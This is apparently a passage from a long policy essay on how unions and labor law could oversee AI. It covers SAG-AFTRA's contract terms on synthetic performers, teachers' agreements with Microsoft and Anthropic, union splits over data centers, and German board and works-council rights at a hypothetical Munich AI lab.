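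A producer now needs an "articulable business reason" before scanning someone. The producer doesn't have to volunteer that reason, so an actor who wants to know it will have to ask.

The contract also bars studios from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. This protects the union's ability to defend the rest of the contract, because a strike pressures a studio by stopping production. That pressure would be much weaker if the studio could finish the season with replicas of the striking performers.

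In the best-known change, the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and stated that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They have to show this value over both a live actor and a digital replica. The summary describes the clause as a statement of what producers intend, though some press accounts call it a ban with an exception. The summary also says the union can seek damages if producers violate the clause, so an arbitrator may have to decide what counts as violating a stated intention.

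Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed the longer term for stability, and the actors' union agreed after the employers made it worthwhile, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Four years is a long time to keep the same rules for AI, given that ChatGPT had been public for less than four years when members voted on these deals.

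### Video games, commercials and animation

Video-game performers went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI, and stayed out for almost eleven months. In July 2025, about 95 percent of those voting approved a contract that requires informed consent for various uses of AI. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, so video games had a version of this protection a year before film and television did.

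The same contract has a more automatic remedy for late payment. Employers must pay performers within 12 business days of the work or the paperwork, whichever comes later. If they don't, they owe damages fixed in advance by the contract, which grow if they still don't pay after notice, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Nobody has to prove a loss from the delay. The film contract's rule on synthetic performers sets no such damages, so the union must argue over the amount each time.

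SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025) went further on training data. The union describes their terms as the first restrictions on using performers' work to train AI models.

Animation needed a different rule because its actors often play animals and robots. The notice requirement in the 2023 film contract covered only human roles, but a television animation contract extended it to any synthetic voice producers create with generative AI, according to a SAG-AFTRA leaflet. Members ratified new animation contracts in October 2026 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). These expand the AI protections again, according to *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026).

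### Casting a synthetic performer

Suppose a streaming service wants an AI-generated character to play the detective's young assistant in a crime series. Nobody has used the 2026 rules in public yet, but the Association of Talent Agents' summary and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* indicate roughly what would happen.

1. The studio checks whether the character counts as a synthetic. It does if it looks like a real human, resembles no identifiable performer, and has no human actor in the role. If the studio hires someone to provide the voice, the character falls outside the definition, though the voice actor then has a job.
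2. The studio notifies SAG-AFTRA, and the two sides bargain on a fixed schedule.
3. The studio has to show that the synthetic adds significant value. It might argue that the assistant gets thrown off buildings. The union would ask why a replica of a consenting, paid actor couldn't do the same.
4. The two sides may settle. The studio might pay the union or one of its benefit funds, use a replica instead, or hire an actor.
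5. If they can't agree, the union can take the case to arbitration and ask for damages, which don't have to stop at what an actor would have earned.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the whole process to take about a month. A month matters to a production that has already booked sound stages and a crew. It is also fast for a legal dispute. One way to keep arbitration quick is to name the arbitrators in advance, as the writers' contract does, with separate lists for Los Angeles and New York.

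The possibility of higher damages in step 5 is important. Let W be what a human actor would cost, S the cost of making the synthetic, p the chance that the union takes the case to arbitration and wins, and D the damages. If the studio cares only about money, it saves by breaking the rule whenever:

S + p × D < W

Suppose the actor would cost $40,000, the synthetic costs $10,000 and the union has an even chance of winning. If damages only matched the actor's pay, the studio could expect to spend $10,000 plus half of $40,000, or $30,000, which is still cheaper than hiring the actor. Damages would have to exceed $60,000 before breaking the rule cost more, or $120,000 if the union's chance fell to one in four.

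This leaves out legal fees, delay and bad publicity, all of which should make studios more careful. But it shows why a cap at the actor's pay would have been a weak deterrent. The new wording removes the cap but doesn't require arbitrators to award more.

Before the talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a simpler rule, under which a studio that used a synthetic performer would pay a union fund whatever it would have paid an actor. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, a widely publicized AI-generated actress. In the example, the synthetic would always cost $50,000, against $40,000 for the human, and nobody would have to argue about its value. Studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them.

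The 2023 contract limited the remedy for claims over synthetic performers to money, and the summary of the 2026 terms mentions only damages, so an arbitrator who ruled for the union might have no power to remove a synthetic performer from a series. SAG-AFTRA can argue its case before filming, but if the studio goes ahead anyway, the union can probably win only a payment afterwards. By contrast, a Swedish safety representative can stop dangerous work until the work environment authority decides the dispute.

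### Few cases so far

No arbitration ruling on the AI terms of the film and television contracts appears to have become public by December 2026. This is only weak evidence that studios are complying, because most arbitration is private, many disputes settle early, and the studios say that by May 2026 they had barely begun to consider synthetic performers.

In the clearest public dispute, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board in May 2025 against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic Games, over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game Fortnite. The family of James Earl Jones, who originated the voice, had agreed to its use. The union objected that the company, without notice or bargaining, had replaced the work of performers who had imitated Jones in earlier games. Consent from the person being replicated does not protect other performers who may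 lose work to the replica.

RedShark News reported that critics of the 2026 deal within SAG-AFTRA found the phrase "significant additional value" too vague. They have a point, since the contract doesn't define it. A studio could claim that a synthetic performer adds value because it never ages between seasons, or because audiences are curious about it. The union would dispute both claims, but an arbitrator might not agree with the union.

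The union's leaders replied that the test, backed by arbitration, will limit synthetic performers to a few unusual situations. Crabtree-Ireland also argued that the uncertainty helps the union, because a studio can't know whether it will win. This is plausible for the first few cases, but if arbitrators then accepted weak reasons, studios would learn which arguments work and the uncertainty would stop deterring them. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, expects early cases to be the basis for more concrete terms in the next contract.

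Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged members' broader fear that studios will adopt both technologies on a large scale and leave working actors with far fewer jobs. The contracts make replacing an actor more expensive and require the studio to explain itself, but they don't guarantee any number of roles. Their strongest commitment is that human performers "will continue to perform services" under the contract, which a studio could satisfy while hiring many fewer of them.

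### The contracts bind studios, not AI developers

These terms bind companies that make films, shows, games or commercials. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such contract with either union, and the rules on credit, consent and synthetic performers apply to a lab's models only when a studio uses them. The unions' main link to AI developers is through training data. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract, in a paragraph nearly identical to one in the writers' contract, requires a studio that sells an outside AI company the right to train on performances to notify the union and discuss the license if asked.

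The guild gets a letter and a meeting when a developer pays a studio for its scripts, but not when a developer copies them without permission, because then there is no license for the studio to report. The guild regards such copying as theft, but studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so the guild often depends on them to sue. Written By has published the guild's call for studios to "come off the sidelines".

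Another part of the actors' contract suggests how a union could extend some of its terms to companies it never negotiated with. A studio that sells a performer's digital replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless SAG-AFTRA approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the same rules, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and can't withhold approval unreasonably.

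A similar condition on training licenses would bring AI developers under some of the unions' rules. For example, a studio might license its films only to a lab that agreed to record how it used them and to arbitrate complaints. Neither union won such a condition in 2026. Such a condition would give the unions a say only over the use of scripts and performances, and a lab could comply without telling them how it tests its models.

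## Do unions outside the labs seek a say over AI developers?

Outside Hollywood, a few American unions have dealt directly with AI developers. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, formed a partnership with Microsoft in 2023. In autumn 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) reached binding agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic. But most union demands about AI still concern the employers who use it.

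### The Microsoft partnership

In the joint announcement from Microsoft (2023) and the AFL-CIO, which then had 12.5 million members, the company agreed to:

- teach labor leaders and workers about AI, in sessions run by its own experts and workshops lasting through 2026;
- bring them together with its AI developers at "labor summits", where they could give feedback on products;
- join the federation in lobbying for apprenticeships, technical education and other help for workers.

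The partnership also includes a neutrality framework, under which Microsoft respects its employees' right to unionize and doesn't campaign against it.

The announcement does not oblige Microsoft to change a product when workers object to it. Social Europe noted a month later that little was known about the terms beyond the press release. The results are also hard to judge. In 2024 Microsoft held a two-day summit with union leaders at its headquarters, closed to the press and public. When GeekWire asked how unions' feedback would influence AI products, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, mentioned work with the AFT on automating teachers' routine tasks, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint presentations. Microsoft had a commercial reason to build that anyway, though teachers may welcome the time saved. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said the two sides had not yet disagreed.

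The partnership was still in place in April 2026, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). There appears to be no public example of a union's objection stopping or delaying a Microsoft product.

Neutrality may matter more in the long run. Microsoft had already made a similar agreement with the Communications Workers of America covering its video-game staff, and in December 2023 the union won contract language on AI at the company's ZeniMax studio. The language sets no detailed limits, but workers can generally pursue violations of a union contract through a grievance procedure, and sometimes to arbitration (Insurance Journal, 2023). Microsoft's AI researchers could presumably organize under the same policy, but unions had made little headway among the company's engineers when GeekWire covered the summit.

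### What the AFL-CIO asks for

The AFL-CIO union federation published eight principles in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and its convention adopted them in June 2026 as part of *Resolution 7* (2026). Some of the demands would protect jobs and income, while others would give workers or the public more control over the technology.

| Demand | Who would have to act | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of job losses, retraining and income support | Employers and government | Jobs |
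| Bargaining before an employer adopts AI | Employers | Jobs and control |
| Human review of automated hiring, discipline and firing | Employers | Control |
| Consent and payment for training on creative work | Developers | Jobs and income |
| Testing before and during use | Developers or employers | Control |
| Liability for AI that harms workers or the public | Developers and employers | Control |
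| Protection for workers who report harms and misuse | Government and employers | Control |
| A role for unions in publicly funded AI research | Government and researchers | Control |

The federation's demands on testing and liability would affect developers the most. It also wants the government to include unions in publicly funded AI research, arguing that workers know their daily needs better than a "distant engineer". A condition on public research grants would hardly affect frontier labs, which get most of their money from investors and customers.

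The convention resolution more boldly calls for working people to decide "how and whether" AI is developed. But the AFL-CIO did not ask for seats on labs' boards, access to their safety tests or the power to block a release. Its Tech Institute helped lead a 2026 letter to Congress that was mainly about employers' use of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, signed the letter later, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

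Unions have also joined broader campaigns. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than 100 union groups and officials signed a letter warning that the summit could marginalize the workers most affected by AI, Verdict reported. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) focuses more on "keeping humans in charge" of AI than on jobs. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, as did the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Pause AI and several religious organizations. Endorsements add political weight but give the unions no rights against a developer.

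### The teachers' agreements

The AFT has gone further than the federation. In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to an AI safety and privacy standard for schools, and in November AFT (2026) announced a binding agreement with Anthropic. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, had called anything short of enforceable terms "simply a wish list".

The arrangement works in three steps:

1. A developer signs the standard with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body that the AFT founded with AI companies.
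2. A school district asks the developer to add the protections to its own contract. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) requires the developer to have them available within 90 days of the agreement taking effect.
3. If the developer then breaks the terms, the district can end the contract and seek damages, according to AFT.

Some of the terms limit what a developer can sell to schools. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* bans AI companions (chatbots that simulate a personal relationship) and requires human review of high-risk decisions. The company can't train models on students' or teachers' data, with a narrow exception for safety and security. It must report data breaches within 72 hours. If it doesn't fix a violation, use of its AI must pause or end.

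A gap in the privacy terms lets Microsoft improve its products with de-identified data about how people use its tools, though it may not train AI models on that data. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) notes research showing that AI models can often identify people from supposedly anonymous information by combining scattered details.

This is the closest any of these unions has come to the third-party role that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. But the right to enforce the standard in a school belongs to the district, and a small district without a lawyer who knows about AI may never ask for the terms or may not notice a violation. The agreement covers products for schools and gives teachers no say over how Anthropic tests its most capable models or when it releases them.

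Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were also the AFT's partners in the $23 million, five-year program that created the academy, so the union would have something to lose if it fell out with all three. That doesn't mean the companies bought its agreement, and the AFT says it spent months in tough negotiations with Microsoft. Josh Golin of Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology, praised the Microsoft deal but said that legislators should have set the rules for the whole industry, with attorneys general able to enforce them, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*.

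### The split over data centers

American unions mostly agree that AI needs regulation, but they disagree about whether to slow the construction of AI data centers. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to construction until Congress passed protections against AI in the workplace, and about half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions stood with him. Only the leaders from National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Of those two unions, only the nurses' union formally endorsed the bill.

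The nurses object to hospitals using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing levels and override nurses' judgment. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants, wants rules on surveillance and displacement before the industry grows further. Others worry more about the data centers themselves. For example, *Data Centers* (2026), by the public employees' union AFSCME, raises concerns about how much water they use.

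Construction unions have an equally direct interest in getting data centers built. The alliance North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) represents more than 3 million workers in the United States and Canada. Its members' jobs end when a project does, and other work is scarce. According to Mills Rodrigo's *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026), private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 would have been almost 8 percent lower than a year earlier without data centers. NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, disputes that the jobs are only temporary, saying each center needs scores of people or more to maintain and upgrade it.

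NABTU has a training partnership with OpenAI and a labor agreement for building a data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Michigan. In return, union members turn up at council meetings to support data centers, and the electricians' union, which has about 900,000 members, asked members to lobby Congress against construction bans. Pennsylvania state senator Katie Muth told Fortune (2026) that a weaker, union-backed bill had made it hard to win support for tighter data center rules.

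The AFL-CIO settled on a position most of its unions could accept. Its convention demanded that union members build the data centers and that the companies pay their share of energy and water costs. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that several union leaders there opposed a moratorium. The AFT didn't call for one either, and Weingarten said it was deferring to the federation. Nelson thought the resolution fell short. Arria's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026) reported that some rank-and-file members also object to their leaders embracing AI.

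This dispute matters for oversight because construction is where unions have the most power over the labs. To train a larger model, a lab needs more computing capacity and electricians to install it. Building unions could in theory ask for independent safety testing in exchange for their labor. But their members would lose work if construction were delayed, and a dangerous model would threaten them no more than anyone else. The nurses have more reason to press for controls on AI but less power to win them, because the labs can build data centers without nurses.

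### Data workers in Kenya

In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that the outsourcing firm Sama had paid data workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The labels helped OpenAI build a filter for toxic text.

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for ChatGPT, Facebook or TikTok met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. Former workers on an OpenAI project also petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions and regulate this kind of outsourcing. Their main concerns were low pay, insecure contracts and inadequate psychological care.

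Data workers have made mostly legal and organizational gains, which haven't given them a bargaining relationship with a frontier lab. In 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators who had lost their jobs to pursue a case against Meta as well as its contractors. The ruling makes it harder for a technology company to avoid a lawsuit by hiring through a local firm, though it didn't decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. In Nairobi in 2025, unions from several countries launched a global alliance of content moderators.

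### Google's contract raters

Contractors in the United States rate answers from Google's AI for accuracy and safety, and some have organized with the Alphabet Workers Union. They have asked for higher pay, more secure work and enough time to check answers properly. Raters employed by the contractor Appen won a raise to at least $14 an hour in early 2023.

Later that year one of them, Ed Stackhouse, warned Congress that rushed checks could make Google's chatbot dangerous. *Wired* reported that in 2025 another contractor, GlobalLogic, laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board alleging retaliation. Google said they were employed by GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, not by Google.

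Raters can know things that lab staff would struggle to find in the data. If a contractor allows three minutes to check a medical answer that needs ten, some raters will guess. The lab might notice this by giving the same answer to several raters and looking for disagreements. But if every rater follows the same bad instruction, their ratings will agree and the data will look reliable. The raters and their supervisors would know what went wrong, but the supervisors have little reason to tell the lab.

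The people who label abusive text have similar knowledge. They may see that the categories don't fit what people write in Swahili, or that exhausted colleagues have stopped reading carefully. But they usually don't know how the lab uses their labels or how the finished model performs in other tests. Their evidence would be most useful to an overseer who could compare it with the lab's records. Confidentiality agreements and fear of losing the next contract make it hard for them to share this evidence.

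### The security guards

In September 2026, about 14,000 security guards in California authorized a strike. They work for contractors such as Allied Universal at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce. Their union had spent about five months negotiating for higher wages, better health care and more training, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026).

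The vote gave the union a strike threat to use in bargaining, but it didn't settle the contract or set a strike date. In late August, before the vote, Anthropic had told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days after Allied Universal warned of a strike. The union said it had neither authorized nor threatened one.

The guards made no demands about AI models, and their work gives them little insight into how a model behaves. But they may know about security problems that researchers never see, such as a door that doesn't lock or visitors who get in without a check. Those problems matter at a company whose models are worth stealing and whose staff have received threats. The extra training the guards demanded could therefore improve safety at a lab, even though they asked for it in an ordinary contract dispute.

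### Could a federation be the third party?

A federation like the AFL-CIO would bring knowledge of what happens after a lab releases a product. Its members include nurses who use AI in hospitals and teachers who use it in class. If a model gave dangerous medical advice, nurses in several states might notice the pattern before the developer did. The Service Employees International Union, the guards' union, has rejoined the federation after more than two decades, People's World reported in *AFL-CIO's 30th Constitutional Convention kicked off in Minneapolis*.

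The AFL-CIO has far less expertise in how models work. Under the 2023 partnership, Microsoft's staff taught union leaders about AI. This is a useful introduction, but an overseer also needs teachers who don't work for the company it oversees. The AFL-CIO would have to hire specialists or work with a technical group to judge whether a lab had properly tested its models' ability to help with biological weapons.

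The federation could afford a small office of specialists more easily than most data workers' groups could. It has 65 unions, nearly 15 million members, lobbyists, lawyers and a presence in every state. But campaigns on wages, health care and organizing would compete for the same money. AI could also shrink the membership. Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that workers displaced by AI may lose their roles before they see themselves as a group that could unionize.

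Independence would be harder to secure. A lab can win unions over without bribery by offering construction work to one and a training program to another. Ayres and Braithwaite expected rival groups to expose leaders who got too close to a company. Open criticism from flight attendants and rank-and-file members is some sign of that, but it hasn't changed the federation's position on data centers.

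The AFL-CIO also does not represent the public, despite its large membership. Only about 11 percent of US construction workers and about 6 percent of other private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2025. Its members do not include the Kenyan data workers or most of the people whom a dangerous model might harm.

A legislature that wanted a union as the third party could start with uses of AI that union members see every day. For example, it could let the nurses' union inspect the test results of AI sold to hospitals and take the developer to court over false safety claims. For dangers that wouldn't become visible in any workplace in time, it could fund a separate technical office where any union or contractor could bring evidence. The building trades should have no veto over that office's decisions, since a finding that a lab must stop training could also stop work on its next data center.

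## What would German codetermination law give the staff of an AI firm?

German law gives employees a say in a company's internal decisions, which the teachers' agreement with Anthropic does not cover. Employees elect part of the supervisory board in larger companies, and they can elect a works council at almost any workplace with five or more permanent staff. Their representatives on the board can vote on some of the company's biggest decisions, but the shareholders' side can outvote them. A works council has more power, but over a much narrower range of subjects.

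### Who sits on the board

The employees' share of the seats depends on the size of the company and its industry.

| | One-third law (2004) | Half-and-half law (1976) | Coal and steel law (1951) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies above | 500 employees | 2,000 employees | 1,000 employees |
| Employee side's seats | One-third | Half | Half of the seats, apart from one neutral member's |
| Who prevails if the two sides disagree | Shareholders, who have a majority | The chair, normally from the shareholders' side | The neutral member |

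Under the *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004), all adult employees can vote for their representatives. If there are one or two employee seats, people who work for the company must fill them. If there are more, at least two must go to employees, and outsiders such as union officials can take the rest.

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) reserves board seats for unions. A company with up to 10,000 staff normally has a 12-seat board, split equally between the shareholder and employee sides. The employee side consists of four employees and two union representatives. Above 20,000 staff, the board has 20 seats, and the employee side consists of seven employees and three union representatives. A smaller company can choose the 20-seat board in its articles.

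One of the employees must come from the executive staff, a legal category of senior managers, and may see a dispute much as the company's leaders do. The union representatives might find it easier to oppose the chief executive because their careers don't depend on the company, but at an AI lab they might know the least about the models.

The *Co-determination Law* (1951), which covers coal and steel companies that usually employ more than 1,000 people, comes closest to real parity. Its boards include a neutral member whom the other members jointly nominate, so neither side controls the deciding vote.

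### How a ten-to-ten vote ends

Suppose that a lab in Munich is a German stock corporation with 3,000 staff, and its articles provide for 20 seats. The executives want to release a new model, and they need the board's consent. The ten employee-side members want another month of safety tests, while the ten shareholder-side members want to release it now. Under the 1976 Act, the vote would go as follows:

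1. The board splits 10 to 10. A decision needs a majority of the votes cast, so the release doesn't pass.
2. The board votes again on the same question and splits 10 to 10 again.
3. The chair now has a second vote and uses it for the release, which passes by 11 to 10.

The shareholders' side can always secure the chair. In the first ballot, a candidate needs votes from two-thirds of all members, or 14 on a board of 20. If nobody gets that many, the shareholders' members elect the chair and the employees' members elect the vice-chair, who never has a casting vote. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the Act in 1979, and the shareholders' slight advantage was central to its reasoning.

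The employee side therefore loses if everyone votes with their own side. But it wins by 11 to 9 if one shareholder-side member joins it, and by 10 to 9 if one abstains. An investor's representative who fears lawsuits over an unsafe model might do either. The executive staff's representative could also vote with the shareholders, giving them a majority without the chair's second vote.

Appointing executives works similarly, but takes longer. A candidate first needs 14 votes. If no one gets them, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose someone, and 11 votes are then enough. If the board is still deadlocked, the chair gets a second vote. The employee side can delay the appointment of a chief executive it distrusts, but can't block it alone.

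### What the board decides, and what its members can say

All this assumes that a model's release comes before the supervisory board. Germany's Stock Corporation Act, in the English version from the legal database juris, bars the board from managing the company but requires either the company's bylaws or the board itself to list types of transactions that need the board's consent. These lists typically include large acquisitions, investments and loans.

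The Munich lab's board could expand the list of decisions that need its approval to include the release of any model that fails a stated safety test. That would take a majority, so the chair could use the casting vote to defeat the proposal. Employee representatives would need support from the shareholders' side both to add these releases to the list and, later, to refuse one.

If the supervisory board refuses to approve a release, the executives can take the question to a shareholders' meeting, which can approve it with three-quarters of the votes cast. A founder or investor with just over a quarter of the votes could block this, so a cautious shareholder with a stake that large might be the employees' best ally.

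Each board member also has some powers that don't require a majority. Any member can demand a meeting, which must take place within two weeks, and can call it themselves if the chair does nothing. A member can also require the executives to report to the whole board on a subject. An employee on the board who heard the model had failed a test could make sure the other 19 members heard about it. Inspecting the company's records or hiring an outside expert to examine the model would require a board decision.

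Board members must keep confidential reports and discussions secret, even from the colleagues who elected them. Works council members, who have their own duty of secrecy, may share company secrets with the employee representatives on the board, but those representatives have no matching permission to share secrets with the works council. A safety researcher could therefore get a warning to the board through the works council and never learn what the board did about it.

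Employees cannot tell their representatives on the supervisory board how to vote, because every board member owes the same duties to the company. Staff can remove an employee representative early, but only with a three-quarters majority.

### What a works council can block

The Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of consent on a fixed list of subjects. One is, in juris's English translation, "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labor Court has long applied this to any device that is able to monitor staff, whatever the employer bought it for. This covers much modern software, since most of it records who did what and when.

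If the employer and the council can't agree on one of these subjects, either can go to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair or let the labor court choose one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter further and vote again, this time with the chair. The committee's decision binds both sides. Its chair is neutral, unlike the person who breaks ties on the supervisory board, whom the shareholders normally choose.

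In 2021 Germany added AI to several parts of the law. The employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures, and consult it on how they would affect employees. If the council has to assess an AI system as part of its job, the law treats an outside expert as necessary. Employers could previously argue that the council didn't need one. The two sides still have to agree on details such as the choice of expert and the fee. The council must still approve guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals if the employer uses AI to draft them.

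Klengel and Wenckebach argued in *Artificial intelligence, work, power imbalance and democracy* (2021) that AI at work calls for collective labor law. In February 2026 the law professor Martina Benecke gave a talk on proposals for developing the Works Constitution Act, *Rechtspolitische Vorschläge zur Weiterentwicklung des BetrVG*, in which she discussed the introduction and design of AI systems.

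The penalties for violating the right to information are weak. An employer that withholds information about its AI plans or provides it late faces a fine of up to €10,000, a small sum for a frontier developer. A council member who reveals a secret the employer has marked confidential can go to prison for up to a year.

The council can also ask about people who work at the company without being its employees, and see the contracts under which they work. At a lab, this could cover agency staff who rate a model's answers in the office. The council would have a weaker claim to information about data workers whom an outsourcing firm employs in Nairobi.

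### The Hamburg ChatGPT case

A Hamburg labor court decision of January 16, 2024 shows where the right of consent stops. It was one of the first rulings on works councils and AI, according to the legal blog Employment Law Worldview. The employer, a global maker of medical technology, let its staff use ChatGPT and similar tools for work. Use was voluntary, through private accounts at the employees' own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The company put guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked for an urgent order to ban the tools and take the guidelines down.

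The court refused. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, it saw no risk of surveillance because employees used the tools voluntarily and only through a browser. OpenAI might have had records of what the employees typed, but their employer couldn't read them.

The result would probably have been different if the company had supplied the accounts and could see the logs. A lower court made the decision on an urgent application, so other courts don't have to follow it. The case was also about consent, whereas the right to consultation on planned AI applies whether or not the employer can monitor staff.

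An AI lab could not easily do what the Hamburg employer did, because its researchers use the company's own models on the company's own computers, and the lab has good reasons to record what they do. So the consent right would usually apply.

### Releasing a model in Munich

Suppose the Munich lab's works council also wants another month of tests before the release. The board holds most of the rights that could help the council.

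| Right | Who uses it | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to listed transactions | Supervisory board | Can stop it, if releases are on the list and a majority refuses |
| Demanding a meeting or report | Any board member | Forces a discussion, but no delay |
| Information on production and marketing | Finance committee | Gives staff notice, but no vote |
| Consent to longer working hours | Works council | Can slow the work before a launch |
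| Consent to tools that can monitor staff | Works council | None, unless the launch depends on a new tool |
| Consultation on AI at work | Works council | None on customers' use of the model |

In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, the works council appoints a finance committee. It meets monthly, and the employer must keep it informed about production, marketing and investment plans. The employer can withhold documents that would put trade secrets at risk, and an AI lab might well make this claim about its test results. If the finance committee objects, the conciliation committee decides.

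The council's say over working hours would give it more leverage. If engineers have to work weekends to meet the launch date, the company needs the council's consent, and the council could ask for a later date in return. But the law forbids the council to disrupt operations, and a conciliation committee settling the dispute would rule only on the hours, not on the model's safety.

The works council could learn something about a new model before the public did, because labs often give models to their own staff first, and that would be a planned use of AI at work. The council could have its expert examine the model, but the expert's task would be to assess the effect on employees. A flaw that endangered only customers would fall outside that task, even if the expert noticed it.

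The consent right can also hinder safety. Suppose the lab wants to record every instruction its researchers give to AI agents, so that it can trace an agent that breaks into another company's computers. The same records would show how hard each researcher works. The council could withhold consent until the lab limits who can read them, and the monitoring might start weeks late. The delay seems acceptable if the limits stop managers from using the logs in performance reviews, since researchers who expect that would look for ways around the logs.

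### A lab might be exempt

The 2004 and 1976 board laws don't apply to companies that directly and mainly pursue scientific aims. *Tendenzschutz für Unternehmen mit wissenschaftlicher Bestimmung in der unternehmerischen Mitbestimmung* (2016), by the German parliament's research service, describes how the courts interpret this exemption. The Constitutional Court defines science as any serious, planned attempt to find the truth. The Federal Labor Court includes applied research, but not the mere application of existing knowledge.

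An AI lab could argue that training a new model is applied research. Its staff could reply that the company mainly sells access to finished products. No German court appears to have decided the question for an AI developer, and the answer would probably depend on how much of the company's work is research.

Some scholars have wanted a narrower exemption. A study for a union-linked institute argued that a scientific company should qualify only if outside interests don't determine its research questions, methods or use of results. Few commercial labs would pass that test. Before the 2001 reform of works council law, Germany's union federation proposed denying the exemption to companies whose character comes from seeking profit. Lawmakers didn't adopt the proposal, so seeking profit doesn't by itself rule out the exemption.

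An exempt lab would have no employee seats on its board. Its staff could still elect a works council, but they would lose the finance committee and any other rights that didn't fit the company's scientific character. Employees would have less say the more their lab resembled a research institute, even though many of the dangers would first appear in research.

A growing company can also structure itself to avoid the thresholds. Under the one-third law, a subsidiary's staff count toward the parent's 500 only if the two have a control agreement or the parent has fully integrated the subsidiary. Another option is to become a Societas Europaea, a company form under EU law, while the company is still small. Its employees then negotiate over their role on the board, and if the talks fail, the arrangements from before the change generally stay in place. A lab that converted with 400 staff and no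 employee seats on its board could grow to 4,000 staff and still have none.

### Why the law stops short of the US labs

The 1976 Act covers only the German legal forms it lists, and OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. In the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its board. Employing thousands of people in Germany wouldn't change who elects the directors of either parent company in San Francisco.

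A large enough German subsidiary would need employee seats on its own supervisory board. If a US parent ran other companies through a German one, the 1976 Act would treat the German company as the head of that part of the group and count those companies' staff as its own. But this board would supervise the subsidiary's managers, who are unlikely to decide when the parent releases a model.

Works councils reach further, because the law applies to workplaces in Germany whoever owns them. Staff at a US lab's Munich office could elect a council, which would have the usual say over monitoring software and working hours there. But the council would have nobody to negotiate with about a model release unless the local managers had some control over the release.

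### American bills for worker directors

Two bills in Congress would have put employees on the boards of large US companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024) covers companies with more than $1 billion in yearly receipts, which would include OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would need a federal charter, and its directors would have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company materially affects. According to Common Dreams, employees would choose at least 40 percent of the directors.

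Warren introduced this version on December 11, 2024, and the Senate sent it to a committee. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended about three weeks later.

The Reward Work Act would let employees elect at least one-third of the directors of companies listed on a stock exchange, with one vote per employee. It would also ban those companies from buying back their shares on an exchange. Representative Jesús García sponsored the current version, and PolicyRisk's *Reward Work Act* lists its status as introduced. The bill will lapse too unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. It would apply to a lab only once the lab's shares were listed.

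Neither bill would give employees enough seats to win a vote alone. Warren's bill would give them four seats on a ten-seat board, and the Reward Work Act would give them three on a nine-seat board. In both cases they would need two more votes for a majority. But an American board has authority over the whole business, so its directors can take up a model's release without first adding it to a list of decisions that need board approval. Evidence from companies that already have worker directors could help show whether they would use that authority differently from other directors.

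### Who chooses the directors now

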